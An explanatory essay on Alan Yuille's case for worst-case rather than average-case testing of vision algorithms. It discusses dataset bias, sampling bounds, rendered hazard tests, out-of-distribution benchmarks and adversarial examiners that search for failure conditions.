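# Alan Yuille's Case for Worst-Case Testing of Vision Algorithms

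## Yuille's argument against average benchmark scores

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that builds programs to interpret images, such as by naming the object in a photograph or finding the pedestrians in a street scene. Its leading tools since the early 2010s have been deep networks, which are many-layered models that learn their parameters from examples. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled test images. The usual score is an average over the whole set, such as the percentage of images a model names correctly.

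Alan Yuille, a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, argues that average benchmark scores misrepresent how vision algorithms behave in the world. He wants researchers to look for the images and conditions that an algorithm handles worst.

Yuille made the case mainly in three texts with Chenxi Liu, also of Johns Hopkins. The first, *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018; revised January 2019), is a preprint that surveys the strengths and weaknesses of deep networks and discusses testing only in its last pages. In 2019 they published a shorter version, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, in the online magazine The Gradient. It ends with a call to rethink how researchers train and evaluate vision algorithms. In the 2021 journal version, the call to rethink evaluation appears in the abstract, along with a warning that evaluation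 has consequences outside academia. Yuille's lecture slides from about the same time, *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, name two such consequences: flawed measures can create unrealistic expectations, and results on biased datasets can do harm in society.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Lecturers at Stanford teach the standard procedure in five steps. Researchers create a dataset from a single process. They divide it into non-overlapping training and test sets and put the test set aside. They develop the model on the training set. They measure accuracy on the test set only after development is over, and report the result as an estimate of how well the model will do on new cases. The split guards against memorisation, since a model that has only stored the training answers will do badly on other images.

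In symbols, let x be an image, y(x) its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. A loss L measures how bad the answer is. In the simplest case L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, a paper that Yuille co-wrote, define the standard score E as the expected loss over a distribution P of images, and estimate it from N test images:

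E ≈ (1/N) × [L(f(x₁), y(x₁)) + … + L(f(x_N), y(x_N))]

An average-case score is any score of this form. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is the error rate. The estimate is sound only if the test images are random draws from P, so that each kind of image turns up about as often as in P.

In *When Big Datasets are Not Enough*, slides for a 2018 workshop, Yuille recalled that papers in the 1990s could be based on tests of as few as five images, and he credited large annotated datasets with making testing rigorous. But he objects to what these datasets leave out. People assemble them from the photographs they can get and the labels they can afford, which causes dataset bias, a systematic difference between the dataset and the world. Yuille and Liu recount that fish were easy to detect in Caltech101, an early benchmark, because no other object had water behind it. Early captioning datasets showed giraffes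 only near trees, and programs trained on them failed to mention a giraffe that stood in the open. Larger datasets have reduced these problems but not removed them.

### From 13 parameters to the worst case

The central step in Yuille's argument is counting the synthetic images that a graphics program can make. The program makes each image from a list of settings, so the image's contents and conditions are known exactly, and the number of possible images can be calculated. Yuille lists 13 settings for a picture of a single object. Four describe the camera (azimuth, elevation, tilt and distance) and four describe the lighting (number of sources, type, position and colour). Texture and material are one setting each. The other three describe the scene's layout: background, foreground, and the position of the object, which determines what hides it. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the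 program can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images.

Yuille and Liu put this at 10³⁰ times the size of any existing dataset. For comparison, they estimate that a person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ in a year. Scenes with several objects allow even more images, because the objects can be arranged, and can partly hide one another, in exponentially many ways. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

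The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 10³⁹ images. The choice of 1,000 values per setting is arbitrary, and many of the images would look the same to a person, since turning the camera by a third of a degree rarely matters. But even ten values per setting would give 10¹³ images, ten thousand times as many as in a dataset of a billion.

No dataset covers every possibility, and rare cases are the most likely to be missing, including some where a failure would be disastrous. Yuille and Liu point out that datasets for training autonomous vehicles almost never contain babies sitting in the road. They add that datasets tend to under-represent hazard factors, which are conditions known to make a type of algorithm fail. Shiny surfaces, for example, are a hazard factor for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two views.

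They argue that two problems follow. The first is how to train an algorithm on a finite dataset so that it works across the enormous range of real images. For this they favour compositional models, which represent objects explicitly as parts combined by rules and so might cope with combinations absent from the training data. The second is how to test an algorithm on a finite set of images and still have grounds to trust it on others.

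They propose shifting the focus of testing from average to worst-case performance. Decision theory, as they use the term, underlies the theory of machine learning and focuses on average loss, whereas game theory focuses on the worst case because a player must expect an opponent to choose the most damaging move available. A worst-case score is the performance on the hardest admissible input or condition, so a maximum replaces the average in the formula above. Yuille's slogan is "Let your worst enemy test your algorithm!" The Gradient essay warns that average results on a finite dataset "may not be meaningful" if the dataset fails to capture the complexity of the problem.

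Yuille and Liu restrict the search to "admissible" cases, meaning reasonable changes that would not much affect what a human viewer perceives, such as partly covering an object or altering its material. Without this restriction, the search could turn up uninformative failures, since every vision algorithm fails on a completely black photograph. They want to extend the adversarial attack, a small change to a given input chosen to make a model fail, to these larger changes. Yuille's group later built an adversarial examiner, a procedure that looks for a model's weaknesses by choosing each new test based on its earlier answers. They compare the general idea to the way engineers look for the weak points of an aircraft.

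Yuille and Liu describe spending half their conversations criticising deep networks and the other half defending them. They grant that deep networks almost always beat the alternatives on benchmarks, and that most other vision algorithms would be easier to attack. They also accept that the combinatorial explosion may not arise in restricted domains such as medical imaging, where an organ's surroundings vary little. Yuille says the same of computed tomography scans, and describes deep networks as much better than anything else when the domain is well specified and labelled data are available. Yuille and Liu's examples of failure come from the networks of the 2010s and cannot show how often newer models fail, but their points about test sets hold for any model.

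### The baby in the road

Shu and colleagues illustrated the problem of rare disasters with a hypothetical test set for a self-driving car. It contains one million images of normal conditions, in which the car should keep driving, and one image with a baby in front, in which it should stop at once. A policy that ignores the camera and always keeps driving would be right on 1,000,000 of 1,000,001 images, a score of 99.9999%. On a leaderboard, it would rank above a system that brakes for the baby but also brakes needlessly for ten shadows.

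The example is artificial, and a competent engineer would not rank driving systems this way, but it shows why average scores can mislead. An average weights each kind of failure by how often the situations that can cause it come up, and plain accuracy counts a fatal error the same as a trivial one.

It is less clear that the example supports everything said about the size of the image space. Its test set contains the baby, so the fault lies in how the score combines the results. The count of 10³⁹ images concerns a different fault, which is that some cases are missing from the test set. Yuille and his co-authors tend to present the two faults together, but they need different fixes.

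### Sampling error and the size of the image space

A statistician could object that the number of possible images doesn't affect the accuracy of an average score, provided that the test images are a random sample. A pollster likewise needs roughly the same number of randomly chosen respondents in a country of five million as in one of three hundred million.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability from 1963, makes this precise. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it applies to a single fixed prediction rule, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent test cases from the same distribution as future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the measured average and the true one is then no larger than

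√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.0136, so 10,000 independent images are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of possible images, so the result is the same whether there are a million or 10³⁹.

This counts against part of Yuille and Liu's claim that training and testing on randomly drawn samples "becomes impractical if the set of images is combinatorially large". The claim may well be right about training, since a model has to get its knowledge of the world from somewhere, but as it stands it is wrong about measuring an average. They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers on the foundations of machine learning had never directly addressed how large a dataset must be to represent its distribution. Hoeffding's bound addresses this question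 if the purpose is to estimate one model's average loss.

The argument can be rescued, but it takes a further premise, and there are several candidates.

Rarity is the closest to the driving example. A margin of 1.4 points amounts to about 13,600 images in every million, so the score can't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million. Ten thousand random images have only about a 1% chance of including such a case, and a tester would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one. Measuring a model's accuracy on that one kind of case to within 1.4 points would take ten thousand examples of it, or about ten billion random images. The combinatorial explosion matters here too, because there are very many kinds of rare case and each needs its own examples. Even a perfectly accurate average may carry almost no information about any of them.

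Biased sampling is a separate problem. Suppose that one street scene in ten is at night, that a model is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images, and that the benchmark contains only daytime images. The model's true accuracy is 91.5%, but the benchmark will show 95%, and adding a million more daytime images will only make that wrong figure more precise. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that such bias is normal. They think that selecting a representative set of test images is likely implausible in many domains, and that neither larger datasets nor attention to known biases will solve the problem. They go further than Yuille and conclude that testing on withheld images has little statistical foundation. They also propose a different remedy, which is to examine how a model reaches its decisions.

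How bad the bias is has to be measured in each case, and sometimes it may be mild. Yuille recalls that while working on text detection for visually impaired people, he worried about it enough to recruit blind participants, who walked the streets of San Francisco while a camera took pictures automatically. These pictures differed from ordinary photographs mainly in having a greater variety of angles.

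Some of the confusion comes from the word "representative". Clemmensen (2022) lists competing definitions, including a sample whose subgroups have the same relative sizes as in the population, and a sample that matches the population on some characteristic of interest. Yuille and Liu sometimes ask that a dataset represent the underlying distribution. This is close to the first definition, and a modest random sample can approximately satisfy it. At other times they ask that the dataset represent the complexity of the real world, which sounds more like covering every kind of case, and no feasible sample can do that. If babies appear in one frame per million, a test set with one baby in a million images is proportional but nearly useless for finding out whether the car stops for babies.

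Data can also change over time or place, whereas Hoeffding's bound requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the test cases. A car tested in California and sold in Norway meets out-of-distribution data, whose statistics differ from those of the training data, so the bound on its Californian score does not apply there. Yuille and Liu cite a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which methods that did well on some datasets often failed to generalise to others. This is fairly direct evidence that the same-distribution condition fails in practice, at least for the methods of that period.

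The requirement of a fixed prediction rule is also harder to meet with benchmarks. If researchers compare 1,000 models on the same 10,000 images and want the margin to hold for all of them at once, the standard correction widens it from 1.4 to about 2.3 points, which is tolerable. But the correction assumes that nobody used the test scores to design the models, and this is hard to guarantee on a public leaderboard.

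### Weighting errors by their cost

A simpler reply to the driving example is to keep the average and change the loss. Suppose a needless stop has a loss of 1 and failing to stop for the baby has a loss of C. Over the 1,000,001 images, the total loss is C for the policy "always drive" and 1,000,000 for "always stop", so "always drive" is worse whenever C exceeds 1,000,000. Most people would set C far above that. The formula in Shu and colleagues already permits this because it leaves the loss L open, and decision theory does not require all errors to count equally.

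A worst-case score also needs costs. If every error counts as 1, "always drive" fails on the baby and "always stop" fails on an ordinary road, so both have a worst-case error of 100%. With costs included, the worst-case score favours "always stop" for any C above 1, however rare babies are, even though the car would never move. The cost-weighted average is the better guide in this example because it takes account of how often the car would stop unnecessarily.

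It works only if the rare case is in the test set. If babies appear in one frame per million, a random test set of a million frames has about a 37% chance of containing none. "Always drive" then gets a perfect score whatever the value of C. If the set contains one, the result depends on that single image. A high C makes the sampling problem worse, since Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With C at one million and 10,000 test images, the margin is about 13,600 needless stops per image, far more than the average loss of either policy. Sharper bounds exist for rare losses, but they can't provide information about a case missing from the sample.

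Someone also has to know how much harm a failure would do. A rough estimate is enough for failing to detect a child in the road, because any sensible value settles the comparison. It is much harder to estimate the harm from a failure that nobody has foreseen.

Test designers can partly solve this problem by deliberately collecting rare cases. Ten thousand independent images of children in roads, photographed or rendered, would measure a model's accuracy on such images to within the same 1.4 points. The designers could then weight the result by estimates of how often such scenes occur and how much harm errors would cause. This helps only with the conditions they thought to include.

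## Tests on conditions chosen in advance

The most direct way to get difficult cases into a test is to choose the conditions beforehand and make or collect images of each. Yuille's group has done this since 2016, first with computer graphics and later also with photographs.

### One sofa from fourteen viewpoints

In *UnrealCV*, Qiu and Yuille (2016) described a free add-on for Unreal Engine 4, a program for building video games. Researchers can use the add-on to move the camera through a virtual scene, change the lighting and materials, and get the exact outline and distance of every object.

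They tried it on Faster R-CNN, a deep network that finds objects in images. Their copy had learned from the photographs of PASCAL, a standard benchmark for this task. They moved the camera around a sofa in a virtual living room, always pointing it at the sofa from 2 to 2.9 metres away. They scored each viewpoint by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses the object or reports it where it isn't. These are the results for two of the three camera elevations, with a row for each direction around the sofa:

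| Direction | Elevation 30° | Elevation 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.900 | 0.255 |
| 135° | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 180° | 0.588 | 0.148 |
| 225° | 1.000 | 0.296 |
| 270° | 0.710 | 0.649 |

At an elevation of 0°, the scores ranged from 0.319 to 0.930, and the sofa was out of sight from one of the five directions. The remaining scores, 14 in all, had a mean of 0.60. The detector was perfect from two viewpoints and nearly useless from another, although the mean alone would make it look mediocre.

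A benchmark of ordinary photographs could give an even higher score, since people seldom photograph a sofa from steeply above. The nine scores at 0° and 30° average 0.77, while the five at 60°, closer to a ceiling camera's view, average 0.29.

The demonstration used one sofa, one room and one detector, and Qiu and Yuille don't say how many images each score is based on. They suspect that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints, but they did not test this. They report that a person can easily find the sofa from every position, so the failures meet Yuille and Liu's condition that hard cases should still be easy for people.

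Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, ran a broader test of the same kind by rendering 3D models of familiar objects in unusual poses. For objects that they recognised easily in usual poses, the networks were wrong on 97% of possible poses. Many of those poses would rarely appear in photographs, so 97% is not an estimate of the error rate in use.

Alcorn and colleagues also found that two other networks, trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, failed on 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that it failed on. This overlap is less striking than it looks, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 97% if the other two networks also fail on about 97% of poses.

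### A checklist of hazards

Viewpoint is an obvious condition to vary, but testers also need a way to find less obvious ones. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues borrowed one from safety engineering in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). In a hazard and operability study, experts divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then combine each parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what the resulting deviation would mean and what harm it could do.

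Zendel and colleagues divided vision into seven parts, including the light sources, objects, camera and algorithm. They paired 52 parameters with 17 guide words, and working through the 884 pairings took a year. Some of the hazards they found are easy to overlook, such as a lamp that flickers at 50 hertz or light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction. The final list has 947 entries, and anyone can use it to check which hazards a dataset covers. The list still depends on what the experts could imagine, but the pairings led them to consider cases they might have missed. A later driving benchmark, *WildDash*, marks the hazards present in each test case and measures an algorithm's robustness to each hazard.

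Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *UnrealStereo*, a paper that Yuille co-wrote, took four known hazard factors for stereo vision and controlled them in virtual scenes. A stereo algorithm looks for the same surface point in a left and a right image and measures its horizontal shift d, called the disparity. With focal length f and a distance B between the cameras, the distance to the point is

z = fB / d

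so a wrong match gives a wrong distance. Each hazard factor interferes with the matching:

- **Shiny surfaces** look different from the two cameras. The researchers changed the roughness of a television screen.
- **Blank surfaces** offer nothing distinctive to match. They stretched the texture on a room's walls and ceiling.
- **Transparent surfaces** put two objects at the same place in the image. They changed the opacity of a glass sliding door.
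- **Disparity jumps** occur around thin objects, where distance changes abruptly. They placed bamboo, fences and plants in the scene.

They rendered each case from 10 viewpoints and ran five algorithms, two of which used deep networks for the matching or the whole task. They counted errors only inside the hazardous region and treated a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than three pixels.

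More severe hazards usually meant more errors. An algorithm called CoR got 16.1% of pixels wrong on the moderately shiny screen and 27.6% on the very shiny one. On the blankest walls, all five algorithms got about 80% or more of the pixels wrong.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. MC-CNN, which uses a deep network to compare image patches, had the lowest overall error rate on KITTI, a benchmark of street scenes. Its error rate was 4.5%, compared with 4.9% for CoR. On the very shiny screen, MC-CNN got 59.6% of pixels wrong, more than twice as many as CoR.

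Zhang and colleagues correlated algorithms' overall performance with their performance on each hazard factor. They found correlations of 0.25 for shiny surfaces, 0.41 for blank ones, 0.43 for transparent ones and 0.63 for disparity jumps, and concluded that overall scores do not reflect how an algorithm handles hazards. But with only five algorithms, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, so these figures are weak evidence for or against that conclusion.

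### Whether rendered failures occur in photographs

An algorithm trained on photographs might fail on a rendered image simply because the image is rendered. Qiu and Yuille conceded that transfer from synthetic images "remains an issue", and Yuille and Liu argue for synthetic tests only if the images are realistic enough.

In the sofa test, the detector scored 1.000 on the same rendered sofa from two viewpoints, so the artificial look alone cannot explain the score of 0.100 from another viewpoint. Rendering may still make a difficult viewpoint harder, and Qiu and Yuille did not repeat the test with a real sofa.

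Zhang and colleagues did check their results against photographs. Annotators marked the shiny and blank regions by hand in KITTI and in Middlebury, a benchmark of indoor scenes, along with the transparent regions in KITTI. The percentages of wrong pixels for MC-CNN and CoR were:

| Region | MC-CNN | CoR |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, overall | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Shiny, rendered (high level) | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Shiny, Middlebury | 37.2 | 30.5 |
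| Shiny, KITTI | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Transparent, rendered | 46.4 | 30.9 |
| Transparent, KITTI | 42.1 | 44.2 |

The hazards are clearly real. On KITTI's photographs, MC-CNN's error rate was nearly five times as high in shiny regions as it was overall, and more than nine times as high in transparent ones. CoR's large advantage shrank on Middlebury and disappeared on KITTI, where MC-CNN was slightly ahead in both kinds of region.

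Zhang and colleagues describe the agreement between rendered and real results as strong, but the correlations, again based on five algorithms, range from 0.16 to 0.87. The lowest is for blank surfaces on KITTI, and it rises to 0.54 if the comparison uses the moderately blank walls. This suggests that part of the mismatch comes from how severe the rendered conditions are. A tester can make a virtual screen as shiny as the software allows, and nobody knows how often real streets contain surfaces that shiny. On this evidence, rendered tests are more useful for identifying what makes algorithms fail than for predicting how often they will fail or which will perform best.

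### Photographs with one thing out of the ordinary

Researchers can avoid rendering by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Yuille and Liu reproduce a 2018 example by Wang and colleagues, in which a guitar pasted over a monkey in the jungle led a deep network to label the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. They also cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who put an elephant in a room. Yuille and Liu attribute the errors to the networks' relying too much on context, since people carry guitars more often than monkeys do. These individual cases don't establish a failure rate.

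OOD-CV, a benchmark from Yuille's group and collaborators, does give rates, and it uses real photographs. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, searched the internet for ten kinds of object, such as cars and chairs, with queries like "motorbike+batman". They kept images in which only one of five factors differed markedly from the training photographs. Two years later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, enlarged the collection and added occlusion by pasting animals, plants and people over 40% to 60% of the object. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50, a widely used deep network from 2015, classified correctly in each version:

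| Unusual factor | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| Shape | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| Texture | 76.2 | 67.6 |
| Context | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| Weather | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Occlusion | not included | 58.5 |

Every shift lowered accuracy in both versions, but the order of difficulty changed. Of the five original factors, unusual context lowered accuracy the least in 2021 and the most in 2023. The most likely reason is that the new images were stranger in some respects. There is no common scale for comparing how unusual a strange background and a snowstorm are, so a score for "context" depends partly on which photographs the researchers happened to find.

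The effects also depend on the task. Occlusion cut the score of Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the sofa test, from 40.6% to 10.0%. When estimating an object's 3D pose, a standard network lost 17.2 points on unfamiliar poses, while NeMo, a method that explicitly represents the object's geometry, lost 9.8. This gives some support to Yuille's view that explicit structure helps a model go beyond its training data, though NeMo was hardly better than the standard network under unusual texture, context or weather.

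The results for combined shifts are the most relevant to the combinatorial argument. In the 2023 version, unusual pose alone lowered ResNet-50's score by 7.8 points and unusual context alone lowered it by 18.8. Images with both lowered it by 40.4 points, more than the sum of 26.6. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses in all eight combinations that Zhao and colleagues tried for classification. Testing one factor at a time therefore understates the loss when several occur together.

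### Multimodal models and unusual viewpoints

These experiments used networks that are now old. Much current work is on multimodal models, which take in images and text and can answer questions about a picture.

*3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), another paper from Yuille's group, tested such models on where objects are in space and which way they face. The benchmark has 2,100 questions about photographs and 672 about rendered indoor scenes. It repeats each question with the answer options in different orders, and a model gets credit only if it is right every time. On the photographs, random guessing would score 20.9%, and people scored 95.7%. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 44.2%.

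The rendered scenes test viewpoint directly. Each scene appears with the same question from two viewpoints, a common one with the camera level and at human height, and an uncommon one with the camera tilted, near the floor or high up. All ten models did worse from the uncommon viewpoint, by 4.0 to 10.4 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 51.2% to 44.3% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59.9% to 49.5%. (The paper gives Gemini's relative drop as 32.2%, but the accuracies it reports imply about 17%.) As with the sofa, both images in a pair are rendered, so rendering alone can't explain the gap. The gap is far smaller than the sofa detector's, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

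Scores on the photographs have since risen considerably. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports 68.2% for GPT-5 and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports 68.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. The photographs do not come in pairs, so these scores can't be used to tell whether the gap between common and uncommon viewpoints has narrowed. The paired results are for models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

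Work from 2026 has tested related abilities, with mixed results:

- **Moving the camera on a robot.** *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for models that control robots, in which changes to the camera cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. It attributes this to overfitting to the viewpoints used in training.
- **Judging a rotation.** In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could usually tell that an object had turned (84.2%). They were near the chance level of 33.3% when asked roughly how far, at 39.2% against 88.9% for people. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern.
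- **Recognising rotated characters.** *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotated pairs of printed characters as the same character. Models did much better with rotated photographs than with sketches.
- **Combining several views.** On the hardest setting of *MultiView-Bench* (2026), accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
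- **General spatial questions.** *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), from November, gives GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, against 53.6% for GPT-4o. The much older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, a difference small enough to be sampling error on 500 questions.

Newer models are better at spatial tasks but still have some weaknesses with rotation. Only the robot tests closely resemble the sofa experiment, in which the object stays still and the camera moves. These tests suggest that sensitivity to viewpoint is still a practical problem, at least for models trained with a narrow range of camera positions.

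### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to accuracy under shift

A defender of benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that average scores still pick the right model, and there is good evidence for that. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for classifying photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then compared many models on ordinary test images and on images that differed from them in a wide range of ways. In most cases, after they rescaled both sets of scores, accuracy on the changed images rose almost in a straight line with accuracy on the ordinary ones.

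Several results from Yuille's own group fit this pattern. The 2023 version of OOD-CV compares two models on each of three tasks under six shifts, and the model that was better on ordinary images was also better in all 18 comparisons. In 3DSRBench, the rank correlation between the ten models' scores from common and uncommon viewpoints is about 0.92, and the top three models are the same. The clearest reversal in UnrealStereo, which had looked like a counterexample, did not carry over to KITTI.

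This relationship has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues described cases where the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. Training data can also make a model perform better or worse under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from captioned images on the web, matched an older network on ImageNet and far outperformed it on several shifted versions.

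The defence therefore works fairly well for choosing between models with similar training. It is less useful for judging whether the chosen model is good enough. Zendel and colleagues make a similar distinction between benchmarking, which ranks algorithms, and validation, which tries to show that an algorithm can do its job under difficult conditions. Ordinary accuracy would have been a safe guide for choosing between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, the smaller network that OOD-CV compares it with. But someone who needed to recognise half-hidden objects would also have to know that the better of the two gets 58.5% of them right, which its ordinary score of 83.9% does not reveal.

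## Tests that search for each model's failures

In 2020 Shu and colleagues proposed the adversarial examiner to find combinations of conditions that make a model fail and that nobody had thought to test. It learns from the model's earlier outputs, so a few hundred steps might be enough.

### What the examiner measures

Shu and colleagues treat an image as the product of two things. The object z, such as a particular 3D model of a lamp, determines the right answer. The viewing conditions s, such as the camera position and the lighting, can vary within a permitted set S without changing that answer. A renderer g turns the two into an image g(z, s). With the model f, the label y and the loss L as before, the score for N sampled objects is

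E_examiner ≈ (1/N) × [max L(f(g(z₁, s)), y(z₁)) + … + max L(f(g(z_N, s)), y(z_N))]

where each maximum runs over all the conditions in S.

The examiner's score is the average of each object's worst loss across conditions. Suppose a test has one chair and one lamp, each in three views, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the chair and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the lamp. The score is the mean of 0.9 and 0.4, which is 0.65. The plain average of all six losses is 0.3, and the single worst loss is 0.9. The score can never be below the plain average or above the single worst loss.

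This makes it less strict than the worst-case score that Yuille and Liu call for. A model that fails completely on one object in a thousand can still score well. The formula also doesn't handle the baby-in-the-road example. Adding a baby changes the right answer, so it can't count as a viewing condition, and averaging over scenes would hide a failure on the scene with the baby.

An adversarial attack also maximises the loss, but over small changes δ to a given image x:

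max L(f(x + δ), y(x))

The search starts at δ = 0 and stays close to it, so it reveals a failure near one particular image. The examiner searches the whole range of conditions without a given starting view, so it can reveal broader patterns, such as a model failing on most views from below.

### How it chooses the next image

For each object, the procedure repeats four steps:

1. The searcher proposes a set of viewing conditions.
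2. The renderer makes the image.
3. The model classifies the image, which gives a loss.
4. The searcher uses the loss to revise its next proposal.

The procedure needs only the model's outputs, not its parameters. Shu and colleagues tried two searchers.

One search method uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. A small network picks one of 100 values for the first setting, then picks a value for each later setting based on those already chosen. The reward is the tested model's loss, so the network becomes more likely to propose combinations that cause errors. The search takes many steps, but the computation per step stays the same.

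The other uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far, which gives an estimate μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s) for every untried set of conditions. It then tries the conditions with the highest value of

μ(s) + κσ(s)

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. This tends to find weaknesses in fewer steps, but each step costs more as the record grows.

### Results on ShapeNet

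ShapeNet is a collection of 3D models of objects, and the experiment used 55 classes of them. Shu and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet34, on ten rendered images of each training object. From each class they then took the one validation object that got the highest probability for its true class. They fixed the direction of the sun and let the examiner vary nine settings: the sun's strength, a lamp's strength, distance and position (two angles), and the camera's distance, position (two angles) and tilt. The table gives the mean probability that each network assigned to the true class:

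| Network and searcher | 0 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet, Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34, reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
| ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

The column for 0 steps corresponds to ordinary testing. Its figures for the same network differ by four to five points between searchers, so small differences elsewhere in the table may be noise. The falls between 0 and 500 steps are much too large to be noise, and the objects were chosen because the networks recognised them well. ResNet34 did better than AlexNet in every comparison, including at 0 steps, so the search revealed worse failures than ordinary testing but didn't change which network did better.

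To check that the examiner finds real weaknesses, Shu and colleagues created one by training ResNet34 only on views within 30° of horizontal. They then let the examiner use any elevation. For cans, the errors formed two large clusters, one of views from the top and one of views from the bottom. This is reassuring, but the test isn't demanding, because the missing elevations make up two thirds of the permitted range and random views would have exposed the weakness quickly.

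They also varied the number of training images per object. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the mean probability was 63.81% for a network trained on ten images per object, 35.05% for two and 18.92% for one. They do not give ordinary scores for these networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from hidden weaknesses and how much from the networks being worse overall.

### From single scenes to regions of failure

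The examiner grew out of earlier work on attacks that change a scene instead of its pixels. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), Zeng, Liu and colleagues took rendered ShapeNet objects that AlexNet and ResNet-34 classified correctly and looked for barely visible changes that would cause an error. Changing the pixels freely succeeded on 99 of 102 images for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34. Changing the object's colour, position and rotation and the lighting succeeded on only 14 images for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34.

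The examiner's searches on similar networks had no such limit on the size of the change and were far more damaging. The two experiments used different measures, but together they suggest that most of these networks' physical weaknesses appear only after larger changes to a scene. Zeng and colleagues add that a more powerful search might have found more failures among small changes.

*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021), which Yuille co-wrote, suggested that a model's failures usually belong to connected regions of a simulator's settings rather than being isolated flukes, and described a way to find those regions. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) found such regions for programs that estimate the 3D pose of a person's body from an image.

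PoseExaminer runs 320 searches at once from different random poses and rewards them for staying apart. A search succeeds if it finds a pose for which the program misplaces the joints by more than 90 millimetres on average. PoseExaminer then widens that pose into a region, one joint at a time, as long as the program still fails on every sampled pose in the region.

The share of searches that found failures ranged from 75.3% for PARE, the most robust of the four programs, to 97.5% for HMR. These searches used an average body facing the camera, unobstructed, on a white background. When Liu and colleagues sampled new poses from the failure regions, about 99% were also failures. Separate searches over body shapes for PARE all ended at either a very thin or a very heavy body.

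There is also better evidence that these failures matter for real images than there was for the original examiner's. Retraining PARE with some of the failures mixed into its training data reduced its mean error on footage of professional dancers from 99.2 to 87.4 millimetres. Adding the same number of randomly chosen poses reduced it only to 95.1.

### Searching without a 3D simulator

A simulator limits the search to scenes that somebody has modelled. Since 2025 several groups have used image generators and language models instead.

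*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for images in which multimodal models report objects that aren't there. It adjusts a generated image until the model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no leopard. It then searches billions of web images for similar real pictures and keeps groups that repeatedly cause the same error. Across three models and 380 kinds of object, it found more than 19,000 such groups. In one, the model PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, which few experts would have listed as a hazard.

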